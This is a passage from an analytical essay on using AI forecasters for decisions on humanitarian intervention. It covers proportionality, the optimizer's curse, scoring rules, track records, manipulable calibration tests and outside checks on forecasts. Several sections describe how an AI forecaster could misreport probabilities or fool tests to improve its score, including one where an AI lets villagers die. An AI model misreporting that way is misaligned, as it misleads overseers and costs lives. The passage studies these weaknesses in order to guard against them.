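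Chapa is writing about attacks and about training officers to recognise an AI system's mistakes. If the duty also covers decisions to go to war, a government with access to a forecaster that had earned its trust would have to consult it, and would no longer have an excuse for missing the cholera. Better tools have probably raised standards in this way before. Chapa recounts that when 47 American B-29 bombers raided the Yawata steelworks in Japan in 1944, only one of their 376 bombs hit the target area. By the Vietnam War, half of all laser-guided bombs landed within 25 feet of their target. A commander who repeated the Yawata raid today, with guided bombs available, would be reckless. Dorsey warns, though, that commanders who routinely follow an AI's recommendations may lose the ability to judge proportionality themselves.

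The obvious reply is that if the AI stays out, it does so knowing that the militia will kill 8,000 people. It would therefore be odd to treat its knowledge as a special reason not to act. The harm weight reflects the difference between causing deaths and failing to prevent them, and knowing more about both doesn't change that difference. Foreseeing a death also doesn't mean intending it. Any government that goes to war already knows that it will kill civilians, even if it can't say where.

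Better foresight might even turn permissions to intervene into duties. Oberman has argued elsewhere that there are no optional humanitarian wars in realistic circumstances. *Bringing the myth to life* explains his reasoning. He thinks a state may impose the burdens of a rescue on its citizens only if they already have a humanitarian duty to bear them, so a crisis serious enough to justify those burdens also requires intervention. The paper offers three possible exceptions. If Oberman is right, a forecaster that discovers a rescue it is permitted to carry out will usually have a duty to do so.

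This reply defeats the idea that knowledge makes killing worse in itself, but the AI refused in the cholera case because the expected harm was too great. On Hurka's view, it would still have to refuse even if it foresaw that the foreign army's spending would save 2,500 people from dying of poverty, because benefits that come only from the means don't count.

But governments can allow for harms that they can't identify. If rescues like this one usually lead to 2,500 later deaths, the staff should include those deaths in their estimate even if they don't know about the waterworks. The AI would then refuse some rescues that a careful government would launch, because it foresaw unusually high later harm, and launch others that the government would refuse. But the planners of the Iraq War gave too little weight even to risks that officials had pointed out. An intervener that counted every harm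 it foresaw would use force less often than governments like theirs.

### Knowing who will die

The argument for a harm weight near 1 depended on nobody knowing which villagers the rescue would kill. In a group of five villagers, for example, the militia will kill three if nobody intervenes. A rescue will stop the militia, but the rescuers' shells will kill two.

| Villager | Risk of death without rescue, if nobody knows who will die | Risk with rescue, if nobody knows | Without rescue, as the AI foresees it | With rescue, as the AI foresees it |
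|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 40% | Dies | Lives |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | Dies | Lives |
| Carla | 60% | 40% | Dies | Lives |
| Dario | 60% | 40% | Lives | Dies |
| Elena | 60% | 40% | Lives | Dies |

If nobody knows who will die, the rescue lowers everyone's risk from 60% to 40%, and the intervener can truthfully tell each villager that it is in her interest. With a harm weight of 1, saving three people outweighs killing two. But the AI knows that Dario will live if it stays away and die if it comes, so it cannot truthfully tell him that the rescue is in his interest. If his death and Elena's therefore count double, like those of the farmers across the border, the two deaths count as four against three lives saved, and the rescue is disproportionate.

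The philosopher Johann Frick defends the principle behind this argument, that we can justify imposing a risk on someone by showing that her prospects were good when we imposed it. Caspar Hare argues that we should do what we expect to be best for everybody, partly because acting for a group can amount to acting for each of its members in turn. If each villager had their own adviser, all five advisers would recommend the rescue while nobody knew the names, but Dario's and Elena's would object once they knew.

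The problem arises even if the AI is far from certain about the names. Suppose there is one chance in six that it has correctly identified Dario as someone who will live without the rescue and die with it, and that otherwise he faces the same odds as everyone else. His risk of death is then 50% with or without the rescue, so the rescue no longer helps him. States already face a weaker version of this problem, since a government that bombs a barracks knows that the families living beside it are in more danger than anyone else.

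Critics reply that knowing the names changes nothing that matters, because the shells kill the same two people whether or not the AI has worked out who lives in the houses. If knowing the names made the rescue wrong, the AI could make it right by deleting them or by never learning them, and a rule that rewards such ignorance seems to protect nobody.

The villagers would also have rejected such a rule. Before anyone knew the names, each villager would have wanted the AI to launch the rescue whatever names it found, because that gave her a 60% chance of living. If the AI always learned the names and refused whenever it did, her chance would be 40%. Oberman offers some support too, since he thinks that who the victims are matters to the victims themselves but gives an intervening state no reason to prefer one group to another. However, he is discussing which people a state should protect, whereas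 Dario's complaint is that the AI will kill him.

Dario can also object that he never agreed to anything, and that hypothetical agreement isn't consent. The reply is stronger if the AI asked the villagers beforehand and they accepted the risk. An intervener that expects to learn the names later has a good reason to consult people early.

Whichever side is right, an AI that knows the shells will kill Dario and Elena has a clear duty to warn them or aim elsewhere if it can. It usually can, and killing them would then be unnecessary. If a warning works, all five villagers live. The hard question arises only when a warning would also alert the militia, or when striking any available target would kill somebody.

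### The optimizer's curse

A better forecaster could also examine far more plans than a government. This is an advantage, but it brings a danger that Smith and Winkler (2006) described in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if her estimates are right on average, she has probably overestimated the one she chose, because an error in an option's favour makes it more likely to be selected. On average, it will turn out worse than she expected.

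The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. If the options are actually equally good, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is on average too high by the following amounts.

| Options compared | Average overestimate, as a multiple of the typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

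The overestimate is smaller when some options are better than others, because the chosen option is then often the best one. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, the average overestimate for three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 if their true values lie one typical error apart, and to 0.07 if they lie three typical errors apart.

Now suppose that every available plan for rescuing the villagers has a true chance of success of 55%, which is too low for a rescue to be proportionate at a harm weight of 2. A government's staff compare five plans, with a typical error of 10 points in each estimate. The best-looking plan will appear to have about a 67% chance on average, so the government will often launch a disproportionate rescue. An AI with a third of the staff's error would put the best of the same five plans at about 59%, and would usually refuse. But if it searched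 through a million plans, the best would appear to have about a 71% chance, a larger overestimate than the staff's. To overestimate by no more than the staff do, the AI would need a typical error less than a quarter of theirs.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a real search. Most of the million plans would be variations on a few operations, and if the AI misjudged the militia's morale, it would make the same mistake for all of them. A shared error can make every forecast wrong, but it doesn't help one plan beat another, so considering more plans doesn't make it worse.

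Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the forecaster already believed about options of that kind. It moves estimates towards the average, as a government should do when its staff's estimates are noisy. If the plans all have the same chance of success, each estimate should move all the way to the average, and the AI would correctly conclude that its 71% plan has a 55% chance. A correct adjustment removes the expected disappointment however many plans the AI has examined, so searching can do a lot of good. If the plans' true chances varied as much as the AI's errors, the best-looking of a million plans would appear to have a 78% chance and would really have about 66%, so the AI would have found a proportionate rescue that a smaller search would probably have missed.

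The correction assumes that the forecaster knows how much the true values vary and how large its own errors are. It can learn something about that variation from its estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one by the post's author both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods that can estimate the variation among options from the data. If the AI's typical error is 3.3 points and its million estimates typically vary by 4.7 points, it can infer that the plans' true values differ.

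But the AI must be right that its typical error is 3.3 points. Suppose the error is actually 4.7 points and the plans are all equally good. The estimates will still vary by 4.7 points, so the AI will draw the same conclusion. Even if it follows the procedure correctly, it will see a plan with an apparent chance of 78%, correct this to 66% and launch the rescue, although the true chance is 55%.

Rare, large errors can also decide which plan looks best when an intervener compares many plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, such as a misread map, that raises its estimated chance of success by 30 percentage points. A government comparing five plans has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a plan. An AI comparing a million will include about a hundred, and the plan that looks best will almost certainly be one of them.

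The curse also biases the choice towards unfamiliar plans. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows that one charity programme can appear better than another just because its estimate is more uncertain. Similarly, if the AI can forecast conventional operations to within 2 points and novel ones only to within 10, most of the very high estimates will be for novel operations. An AI that picked the plan with the highest estimate without correcting for this would tend to choose the operations it understood least.

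A partial remedy is to forecast the chosen plan's chance of success again, using separate data and a different method. The second forecast played no part in choosing the plan, so the search hasn't inflated it. If the true chance is 55%, the second forecast will average about 55%, apart from any errors it shares with the first. Two forecasts by the same AI may share many errors.

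## What a track record can and cannot show about a forecaster

An AI can correct for its errors only if it knows how large they are, and other people can take its 90% forecasts at face value only if they know how often such forecasts come true. Both would have to learn this from the AI's past forecasts. Proportionality depends on common events, rare disasters, and what would have happened if the intervener had chosen differently. A track record is good evidence about common events, much weaker evidence about rare disasters, and almost no evidence about the results of other choices.

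### Rewarding honest probabilities

Some ways of scoring forecasts encourage people to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that a rescue has a 70% chance of success, and her penalty is the gap between her forecast and the outcome. If she says 70%, the penalty is 0.3 when the rescue succeeds and 0.7 when it fails, which averages 0.42. If she says 100%, the penalty is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, which averages 0.30, so she does best by claiming to be certain.

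The Brier score removes this temptation by squaring the gap. If she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

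A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper but not strictly proper, and gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

The Brier score also splits exactly into two parts, which Foster and Hart (2026) call calibration and refinement in *Proper Calibeating*. Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Refinement measures how well the forecaster sorted likely cases from unlikely ones. The split for the three forecasters of mass killing in the earlier example is as follows.

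| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40% every time) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B (70% or 10%) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The whole difference between B and C is in the calibration part.

Any decision that uses a forecast creates its own proper score, which is how well the decision turned out. Foster and Hart also prove that if forecasts are calibrated, then over a long run nobody who acted on them could have done better by reading every "70%" as some other number, whatever they were trying to achieve. So a government with a harm weight of 2 and a critic with a weight of 4 could both use the same calibrated forecasts.

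All of this assumes that the forecaster cares about its score and about nothing else that its forecast might affect.

### How many cases it takes

A few good forecasts may be luck. Suppose an AI forecasts a 90% chance of success for the rescues it proposes, while a sceptic suspects the true figure is 62.5%, the break-even chance at a harm weight of 2. She first thinks the two figures equally likely, and wants odds of 20 to 1 before she believes the AI.

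A success is 0.9/0.625 = 1.44 times as likely if the AI is right, so each success multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.44. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.375, or about 0.27. Nine successes in a row would be enough, but one failure cancels out between three and four successes. If the AI is right, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

0.9 × ln 1.44 + 0.1 × ln 0.27 ≈ 0.196

per rescue. Since ln 20 is about 3, the sceptic will need about 15 rescues on average. The number rises steeply as the claim gets closer to the threshold.

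| Success rate the AI claims and achieves | Average number of cases to favour it over 62.5% by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15 |
| 80% | 42 |
| 70% | 242 |

Fifteen humanitarian interventions would take a long time to accumulate. An AI could collect cases faster by forecasting wars it takes no part in, but then the sceptic has to assume that skill at forecasting those wars carries over to interventions it does take part in. The cases must also be independent, because fifty forecasts about one war may all fail if the AI misjudged one general.

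Large errors take fewer forecasts to detect. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who gave optimistic ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, when only 15% of them came true. By the same calculation, about six such forecasts would give 20-to-1 evidence of the error, though each took ten years to resolve.

Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to check. If each rescue has a 1% chance of setting off a regional war, the chance of no such war in n rescues is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 5% at n = 299. The AI would therefore need about 300 rescues without a regional war to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. If one war occurred, it would need about 470 rescues in total.

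Even a 1% limit on the risk of a regional war might not be low enough. The rescue with a 90% chance of success is worth 4,400 lives at a harm weight of 2. If a regional war would kill 500,000 people, and those deaths also count double, a 0.44% risk of war cancels the benefit. Showing that the risk is below 0.44% would take about 680 cases without a regional war.

Errors of this kind barely change ordinary scores. If each rescue carries a 1% risk of a regional war, a forecaster who always puts that risk at zero has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, against 0.0099 for one who says 1%. After 50 rescues there is still a 60% chance that no war has happened, in which case their records are nearly identical. Foster and Vohra describe the same problem with fund managers, who can use financial derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding a risk of large losses that is small in any one year.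 The logarithmic score is stricter, since it is infinitely bad for anyone who gave zero probability to something that then happens, but this penalty comes only after the war has started.

Other knowledge can supplement a track record. If the militia's patron has no army within reach, people have reason to think a regional war unlikely, even without a record of 300 rescues. Most of the evidence about very small risks will have to be of this kind, so people must examine the AI's reasons as well as its results.

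### Passing a test without knowing anything

The sample sizes above are for a forecaster who is trying to tell the truth. A forecaster who is only trying to pass the test can do surprisingly well with no knowledge.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which Alice tests Bob by comparing his average forecast with how often the event happened. Bob knows nothing about the events. He says 50% the first time, then 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals always stay within half an event of each other, so after 100 forecasts his average is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency.

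Alice could catch Bob by looking separately at the occasions when he said 100%. This is the usual calibration test, which checks each stated probability against its own results. No deterministic method is sure to pass it. An opponent who knew the method could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can pass in the long run, whatever happens.

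The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature chooses which days it rains, the forecaster chooses the forecasts, and the forecaster's loss is the degree to which he is miscalibrated.

1. Imagine that Nature has to reveal its plan first, including any dice it will roll. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to, say, the nearest 1%. He will be calibrated, apart from rounding and luck.
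2. So for every plan Nature could adopt, the forecaster has a good reply.
3. The minimax theorem says that in a game like this, where one side's loss is the other's gain and both may choose at random, it makes no difference who has to reveal a plan first.
4. So there is a single random method of forecasting that does well against every plan, and the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

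Calibration is therefore a weak sign of knowledge, as forecaster A showed by giving 40% for all twenty crises. It still has some value, because a government that followed an ignorant but calibrated forecaster would in the long run do no worse than by always or never intervening.

A scores much worse than B under a proper score. But Foster and Vohra argue in their 2011 paper that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters and can't validate one on its own. A score of 0.24 is the best anyone could achieve if every crisis really had a 40% chance of ending in mass killing, but a poor result if the crises were easy to tell apart. To tell which is true, the tester would already have to know how predictable the crises are.

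Alvaro Sandroni generalised the result in 2003 to every test that reaches a verdict in a limited time and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The proof is much the same, because a forecaster who knew those probabilities could pass by reporting them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster can guess the range of tests that the tester might use. Olszewski and Sandroni then showed that unlimited time doesn't help either, if the tester uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) concludes that a test open to this kind of manipulation has essentially no ability to reject a strategic expert.

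They also found an exception. Alice can require Bob to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every event after every possible history, such as "if it rains tomorrow, there is an 80% chance of rain the day after." An ignorant forecaster can't pass some of the tests that use these extra predictions. Human experts rarely provide anything like a complete theory. An AI might come closer, since its examiners could keep a fixed copy and ask it about thousands of crises that never happened. But exposing an ignorant forecaster this way can still take an extremely long time.

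### Rivals and hard puzzles

The impossibility results concern a single forecaster facing a tester who knows nothing about the subject. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that choosing between two experts is much easier when one of them knows the true probabilities. The tester multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and compares the two products. This amounts to a likelihood ratio, like the sceptic's calculation above. For any chosen level of reliability, a fixed number of forecasts is enough.

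Comparing a forecaster with a rival can reveal weaknesses that her own record does not show. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether each crisis has a 90% or a 10% chance of ending in massacre. A forecaster who knows nothing about the toss says 50% every time. Judged alone, she has made no mistake, because a coin toss between 90% and 10% is a 50% chance. But a rival who has seen the coin will say 90% or 10%, and after about eight crises, on average, the results will favour his forecasts over hers by 20 to 1.

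Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each expert is calibrated on the occasions when the others made a particular forecast. The woman who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but among the crises that her rival rated at 90%, her forecasts are 40 points too low. An expert who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass this test whatever the others do.

The method has weaknesses if the forecaster is an AI far better than any government. A tester can easily show that the AI forecasts better than the government's staff, but the AI may still be overconfident, so that events it gives a 90% chance happen less than 90% of the time. Foster and Vohra report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that when none of the competing forecasters knows the truth, each can still pass a test designed to pick out one who does. A second AI as good as the first would be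 a useful rival, but if the two learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes. An uninformed forecaster who could predict her rival's forecasts could also copy them.

Another escape relies on the difficulty of computation. By the minimax theorem, a method for passing exists, but finding it may take an enormous amount of calculation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving problems that computer scientists believe to be very hard, such as finding the factors of large numbers. In their test, the outcomes spell out a number in zeros and ones, followed by its factors. The test fails anyone who gave a low probability to the correct factors when they appeared. A forecaster who knows how the sequence is generated already knows the factors, while an impostor would have to work them out.

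Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This is a problem for the argument here, because such tests protect least against the kind of forecaster it concerns. A very capable AI might be able to compute a method for fooling a test, which a government's analysts would struggle to do. Whether an AI with a good record would want to deceive anyone is a separate question.

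### The path not taken

An intervener makes at least two forecasts about each crisis, including one of what will happen if it intervenes and one of what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of them can ever be checked against an outcome, although the discussion so far has assumed that every forecast eventually can be.

Suppose the AI predicts that 8,000 villagers will die if nobody comes and that a rescue has a 90% chance of saving them. The government sends troops, the militia retreats, and 1,000 civilians die in the fighting. The rescue looks like a success, but if the militia would really have killed only 2,000 people, it was disproportionate from the start, because it could be expected to save 1,800 people and cause 1,400 deaths, which count as 2,800. No later event will reveal the mistake, so an AI that always exaggerated the harm of staying out could keep a perfect record.

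When the intervener stays out of a crisis, the outcome tests its forecast of what would happen without intervention. But outsiders tend to intervene in the worst crises, so accuracy in the crises it stayed out of doesn't guarantee accuracy in the ones where it acted.

Scoring only the forecast for the chosen option creates another problem, because the forecaster can influence the choice. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed letting people bet on the results of each option and cancelling the bets on rejected options. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this doesn't reward honesty. Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is really one-third. She earns money for improving the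 forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If she tells the truth, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change that forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she profits from her correction.

The same incentive could be deadly in a rescue. Suppose an AI believes that a rescue has a 70% chance of success, and is 99% sure that a massacre will follow if nobody intervenes. The government sends troops if the forecast is at least 62.5%. If the AI honestly says 70%, the troops go and its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it says 60%, the troops don't go, the AI is scored on its massacre forecast instead, and its expected score improves to 0.01. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore say 60% and let the villagers die, because the massacre is easier to predict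 than the outcome of the rescue.

Chen and colleagues showed what is needed to remove this incentive when several experts forecast in turn. The decision maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are, and must divide each score by the chance that the chosen option had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam paper. If he picks the question at random and gives more weight to questions he was less likely to pick, a student's expected mark is the same as if he had marked everything, so students have no reason to neglect any question. The rule for a single expert allows a few rare exceptions.

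In the rescue example, a government might follow the forecast 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time. When doing the opposite meant inaction, it would multiply the AI's score for its inaction forecast by 20. The AI would no longer gain by saying 60% instead of 70%, because its expected score would count both forecasts in full whichever way the decision went.

The government can make random refusals as rare as it likes, but it cannot abandon them, and people would die because of them. When a rescue has a 90% chance of success, staying out leads to 5,800 more expected deaths than intervening. Refusing 5% of such rescues would therefore add an average of 290 deaths per crisis, and refusing 1% would add 58. Rarer refusals also make the evidence slower to arrive. To observe 15 cases of inaction, the government would need about 300 crises at the 5% rate and 1,500 at the 1% rate. At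 either rate, the 15 refusals would lead to about 87,000 additional deaths.

The government would also have to launch some rescues that the AI advised against, which is worse. At a 20% chance of success, a rescue saves an expected 1,600 people and causes 4,200 deaths. Killing bystanders to test a forecaster, in an operation that everyone expects to do more harm than good, would plainly use them as instruments, and no ordinary view of proportionality would permit it.

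Deciding at random is easier to defend in two situations. If the forecast is very close to the threshold, sending troops and staying out are about equally good by the intervener's own standard, so it loses little by tossing a coin. And if it has troops for only one of two equally urgent crises, it must abandon one of them anyway. Drawing lots would be fair to both groups of villagers and would provide a useful comparison of what happens with and without intervention. But these lotteries wouldn't restore the incentive to be honest about cases far from the threshold. Credibility is also a problem, because the AI would have to believe that a cabinet would stand down because of a lottery while thousands of people were dying.

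Chen and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no lottery. The decision maker asks a single expert for a recommendation instead of probabilities, and rewards the expert according to how well things turn out by the decision maker's own standard. In the worked example, the AI's penalty could be the weighted number of deaths, which is 8,000 if nobody intervenes, 2,000 if the rescue succeeds and 18,000 if it fails. A rescue then has the lower expected penalty whenever its chance of success is above 62.5%, so the AI does best by recommending what the government would want. But because the AI gives no probability, nobody could check its calibration, and anyone who preferred a different harm weight could not rely on the recommendation.

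Competition might also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that whatever one gains the others lose. An AI that steered the government towards an easily predicted massacre would gain nothing, because its rivals would predict the massacre just as easily. The paper proves that in equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option without any lottery. But the rule makes honesty no worse than lying, not always better, and forecasts about the rejected options still can't be checked against outcomes.

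### Forecasts that change the outcome

The forecast can also affect what happens on the chosen path, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. A public forecast can still be accurate, as in the earlier case of the militia that hears a forecast and prepares for it, but that accuracy no longer shows that the forecaster understood anything.

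The villagers' own fighters join the rescue only if they expect it to work, so the AI's forecast can change the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 10% if the AI announces 10%, and 80% if it announces 80%. An AI that always said 10% in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, and it would seem good at recognizing missions that were unlikely to succeed. It would also have a better expected Brier score than an AI that always said 80% (0.09 against 0.16, where lower is better), even though its forecast makes the rescue much more likely to fail.

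Performative effects can even make a proper score reward dishonesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a simple formula in which the chance moves part of the way towards the announcement:

new chance = α × announcement + (1 − α) × original chance.

Let the original chance be 60% and α be one half. If the AI says 60%, the chance stays at 60% and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If it says 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the expected score is 0.20. The AI therefore gets its best expected score by claiming certainty, although the Brier score is supposed to discourage such exaggeration. The exaggeration would also help the villagers here, which makes it harder to object to. But a government that believed the 100% forecast would not prepare for the 20% chance of failure.

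*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that a forecaster can always find predictions that shape events and still meet demanding tests of calibration, and that such predictions aren't always desirable. So when a forecast can influence the result, a tester has to ask both whether it came true and which outcomes the forecaster could have brought about. Sealed forecasts avoid this problem in crises where the AI takes no part, but not in those where it acts on its own forecast, because it already knows what it predicted.

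### Checks that need no waiting

Some checks can begin before any event has happened, and the best developed of these is for consistency. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) ask a model related questions and measure the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against its answers.

For example, an AI might make the same mistake as the two planning teams earlier, giving a rescue a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. A trader could sell it a bet on each outcome, for 70 and 40 cents, where the winning bet pays a dollar. The trader would collect $1.10, pay out $1, and make ten cents whatever happens. Paleka and his colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects its answers by trading against itself in this way. With the logarithmic score they use, these two answers would settle at about a 65% chance of success.

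Consistency checks can test forecasts that will never be compared with an outcome. Suppose the AI puts the chance that the militia's patron joins the war at 20%, and the chance of success at 30% if it does and 95% if it doesn't. The overall chance of success must then be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 95% = 82%. If the AI forecasts 90%, at least one of its figures is wrong, and an examiner can find this out before anyone sends troops. The same method works on forecasts of what would happen if nobody intervened. But it can't show which figure is wrong, and a forecaster can be consistent and still mistaken. An AI that put the patron's chance of joining at 2% instead of 20%, and adjusted its other figures to match, would pass every consistency check.

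Examiners can also backtest an AI by asking it about events that have already happened, while trying to keep it from using anything it could not have known at the time. A backtest could supply 300 cases in an afternoon, whereas live tests can take months or years. But information about the outcomes leaks to the AI in several ways.

The most obvious leak is that a language model may have read about the outcome during training. If an AI that would otherwise average 0.24 remembers a quarter of the outcomes and gets those questions exactly right, its average falls to 0.18 and it looks like a much better forecaster than it is. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. The paper proposes splitting the model's explanation into separate claims, dating each one, and letting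 the model use only those confirmed to have been available at the time of the forecast.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler leaks. Search engines can reveal the answer even when the examiner restricts results to earlier dates. One restricted search returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Researchers often write backtest questions from news reports, and a company that has shut down produces little news. A question about its 2025 results would have been reasonable in 2024, but hardly anyone writing questions afterwards would think to ask it, so the presence of such a question suggests that the company survived.

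This problem would be severe for questions about atrocities. Suppose 10 of 100 tense provinces have a massacre. All 10 massacres make the news and become questions, but only 10 of the 90 quiet provinces do. Half the questions in the backtest have the answer yes, so a forecaster who says 50% every time looks perfectly calibrated. Across all 100 provinces, he would overestimate the danger fivefold. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed at the time of the test, which would bring the quiet provinces back in.

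Past interventions make especially poor backtests. Language models are trained on accounts of Kosovo, Iraq and Libya, so asking one to forecast those interventions mostly tests its memory. Proportionality depends most on how many people would have died if the intervener had stayed out, but historians still disagree about that, so there is no agreed answer to score a forecast against.

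## Who could check an AI's forecasts before it acts

Somebody would have to check an AI's forecast before troops were sent, because past interventions make poor tests and the results of the next one would come too late. Governments already face a similar problem whenever one of them claims that a massacre is coming.

### How outsiders check a state's claims

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty wrote that, ideally, a universally respected, impartial source outside government would report on how grave a crisis was and whether the state concerned was able and willing to manage it (paragraphs 4.28 to 4.31 of its report). Many people suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross, but it refuses to do this because it must stay out of political decisions to be able to work anywhere.

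The Commission doubted that any institution could make the evidence indisputable in every case. It relied on reports that UN bodies, such as the High Commissioners for Human Rights and for Refugees, produce in their normal work, on assessments by other credible organisations, and sometimes on the media. If there was time, the Security Council or the Secretary-General could also send an independent fact-finding mission.

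These sources are useful for finding out what has already happened. A mission can count burned villages and interview refugees, but it can't check a forecast that 5,000 troops have a 90% chance of stopping a militia. The four paragraphs concern just cause, and paragraph 4.41, on reasonable prospects, doesn't name anyone to check an intervener's estimate.

Checks can fail to stop a state from acting on false claims, even when the claims are about present facts. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time and had found no stockpiles. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. As The American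 Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recounts, they found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

Powell's description of mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. German intelligence officers had questioned him, but the Americans had hardly met him. He later admitted that he had made the story up. The Security Council saw drawings of the laboratories but had no chance to question him. An AI's forecast could also go wrong if it relied on a false report, so a checker would need to see the evidence behind it.

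The inspectors had good information but no power to stop the invasion. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, argues that people can hold someone to account only if they can both get information and impose a penalty. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but any member who demanded an explanation from him would soon have been killed.

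### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to supply both in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Their proposal covers force against harm that is neither present nor imminent, which is the kind of force that better foresight would make most tempting. It has five main parts:

1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states.
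2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before it acts.
3. It agrees in advance that an impartial body will evaluate the action afterwards.
4. That body judges whether the statements made beforehand were accurate and whether the force was proportionate. It judges the states that opposed the action too.
5. Whichever side the findings go against pays a penalty.

If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has similar procedures.

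Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report to the Security Council, but it writes the report itself and faces no consequences if the report is poor. Buchanan and Keohane also anticipated that a powerful state might refuse to pay. It could be required to put assets in escrow before the war, much as the United States and Iran used escrow to settle the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member might veto findings against itself, so the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto. An occupying power would keep its duties to the population if the review went against it, but would lose much of its freedom to make decisions.

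Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, collects the main objections to Buchanan and Keohane's scheme. Some critics doubt that it could bind powerful states without something close to a world government. Buchanan replies that these states need credibility and allies, which gives them a reason to submit. Others doubt that anyone can judge a distant threat accurately enough, or estimate how much force it would take to remove it. Banta's own objection is that the scheme neglects what happens after the war. He concludes that if the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken place under its rules, they would not have done enough to prevent the harm that followed. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that Buchanan and Keohane don't show that the target state is liable to attack, a problem that no amount of evidence would solve.

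### Which parts could bind an AI

Disclosure would probably work better for an AI than for a state, because examiners could keep a copy of the AI, go through its data and ask how its forecast would change if a particular report were false. A cabinet's reasons are scattered across meetings and memories, and ministers can refuse to discuss them.

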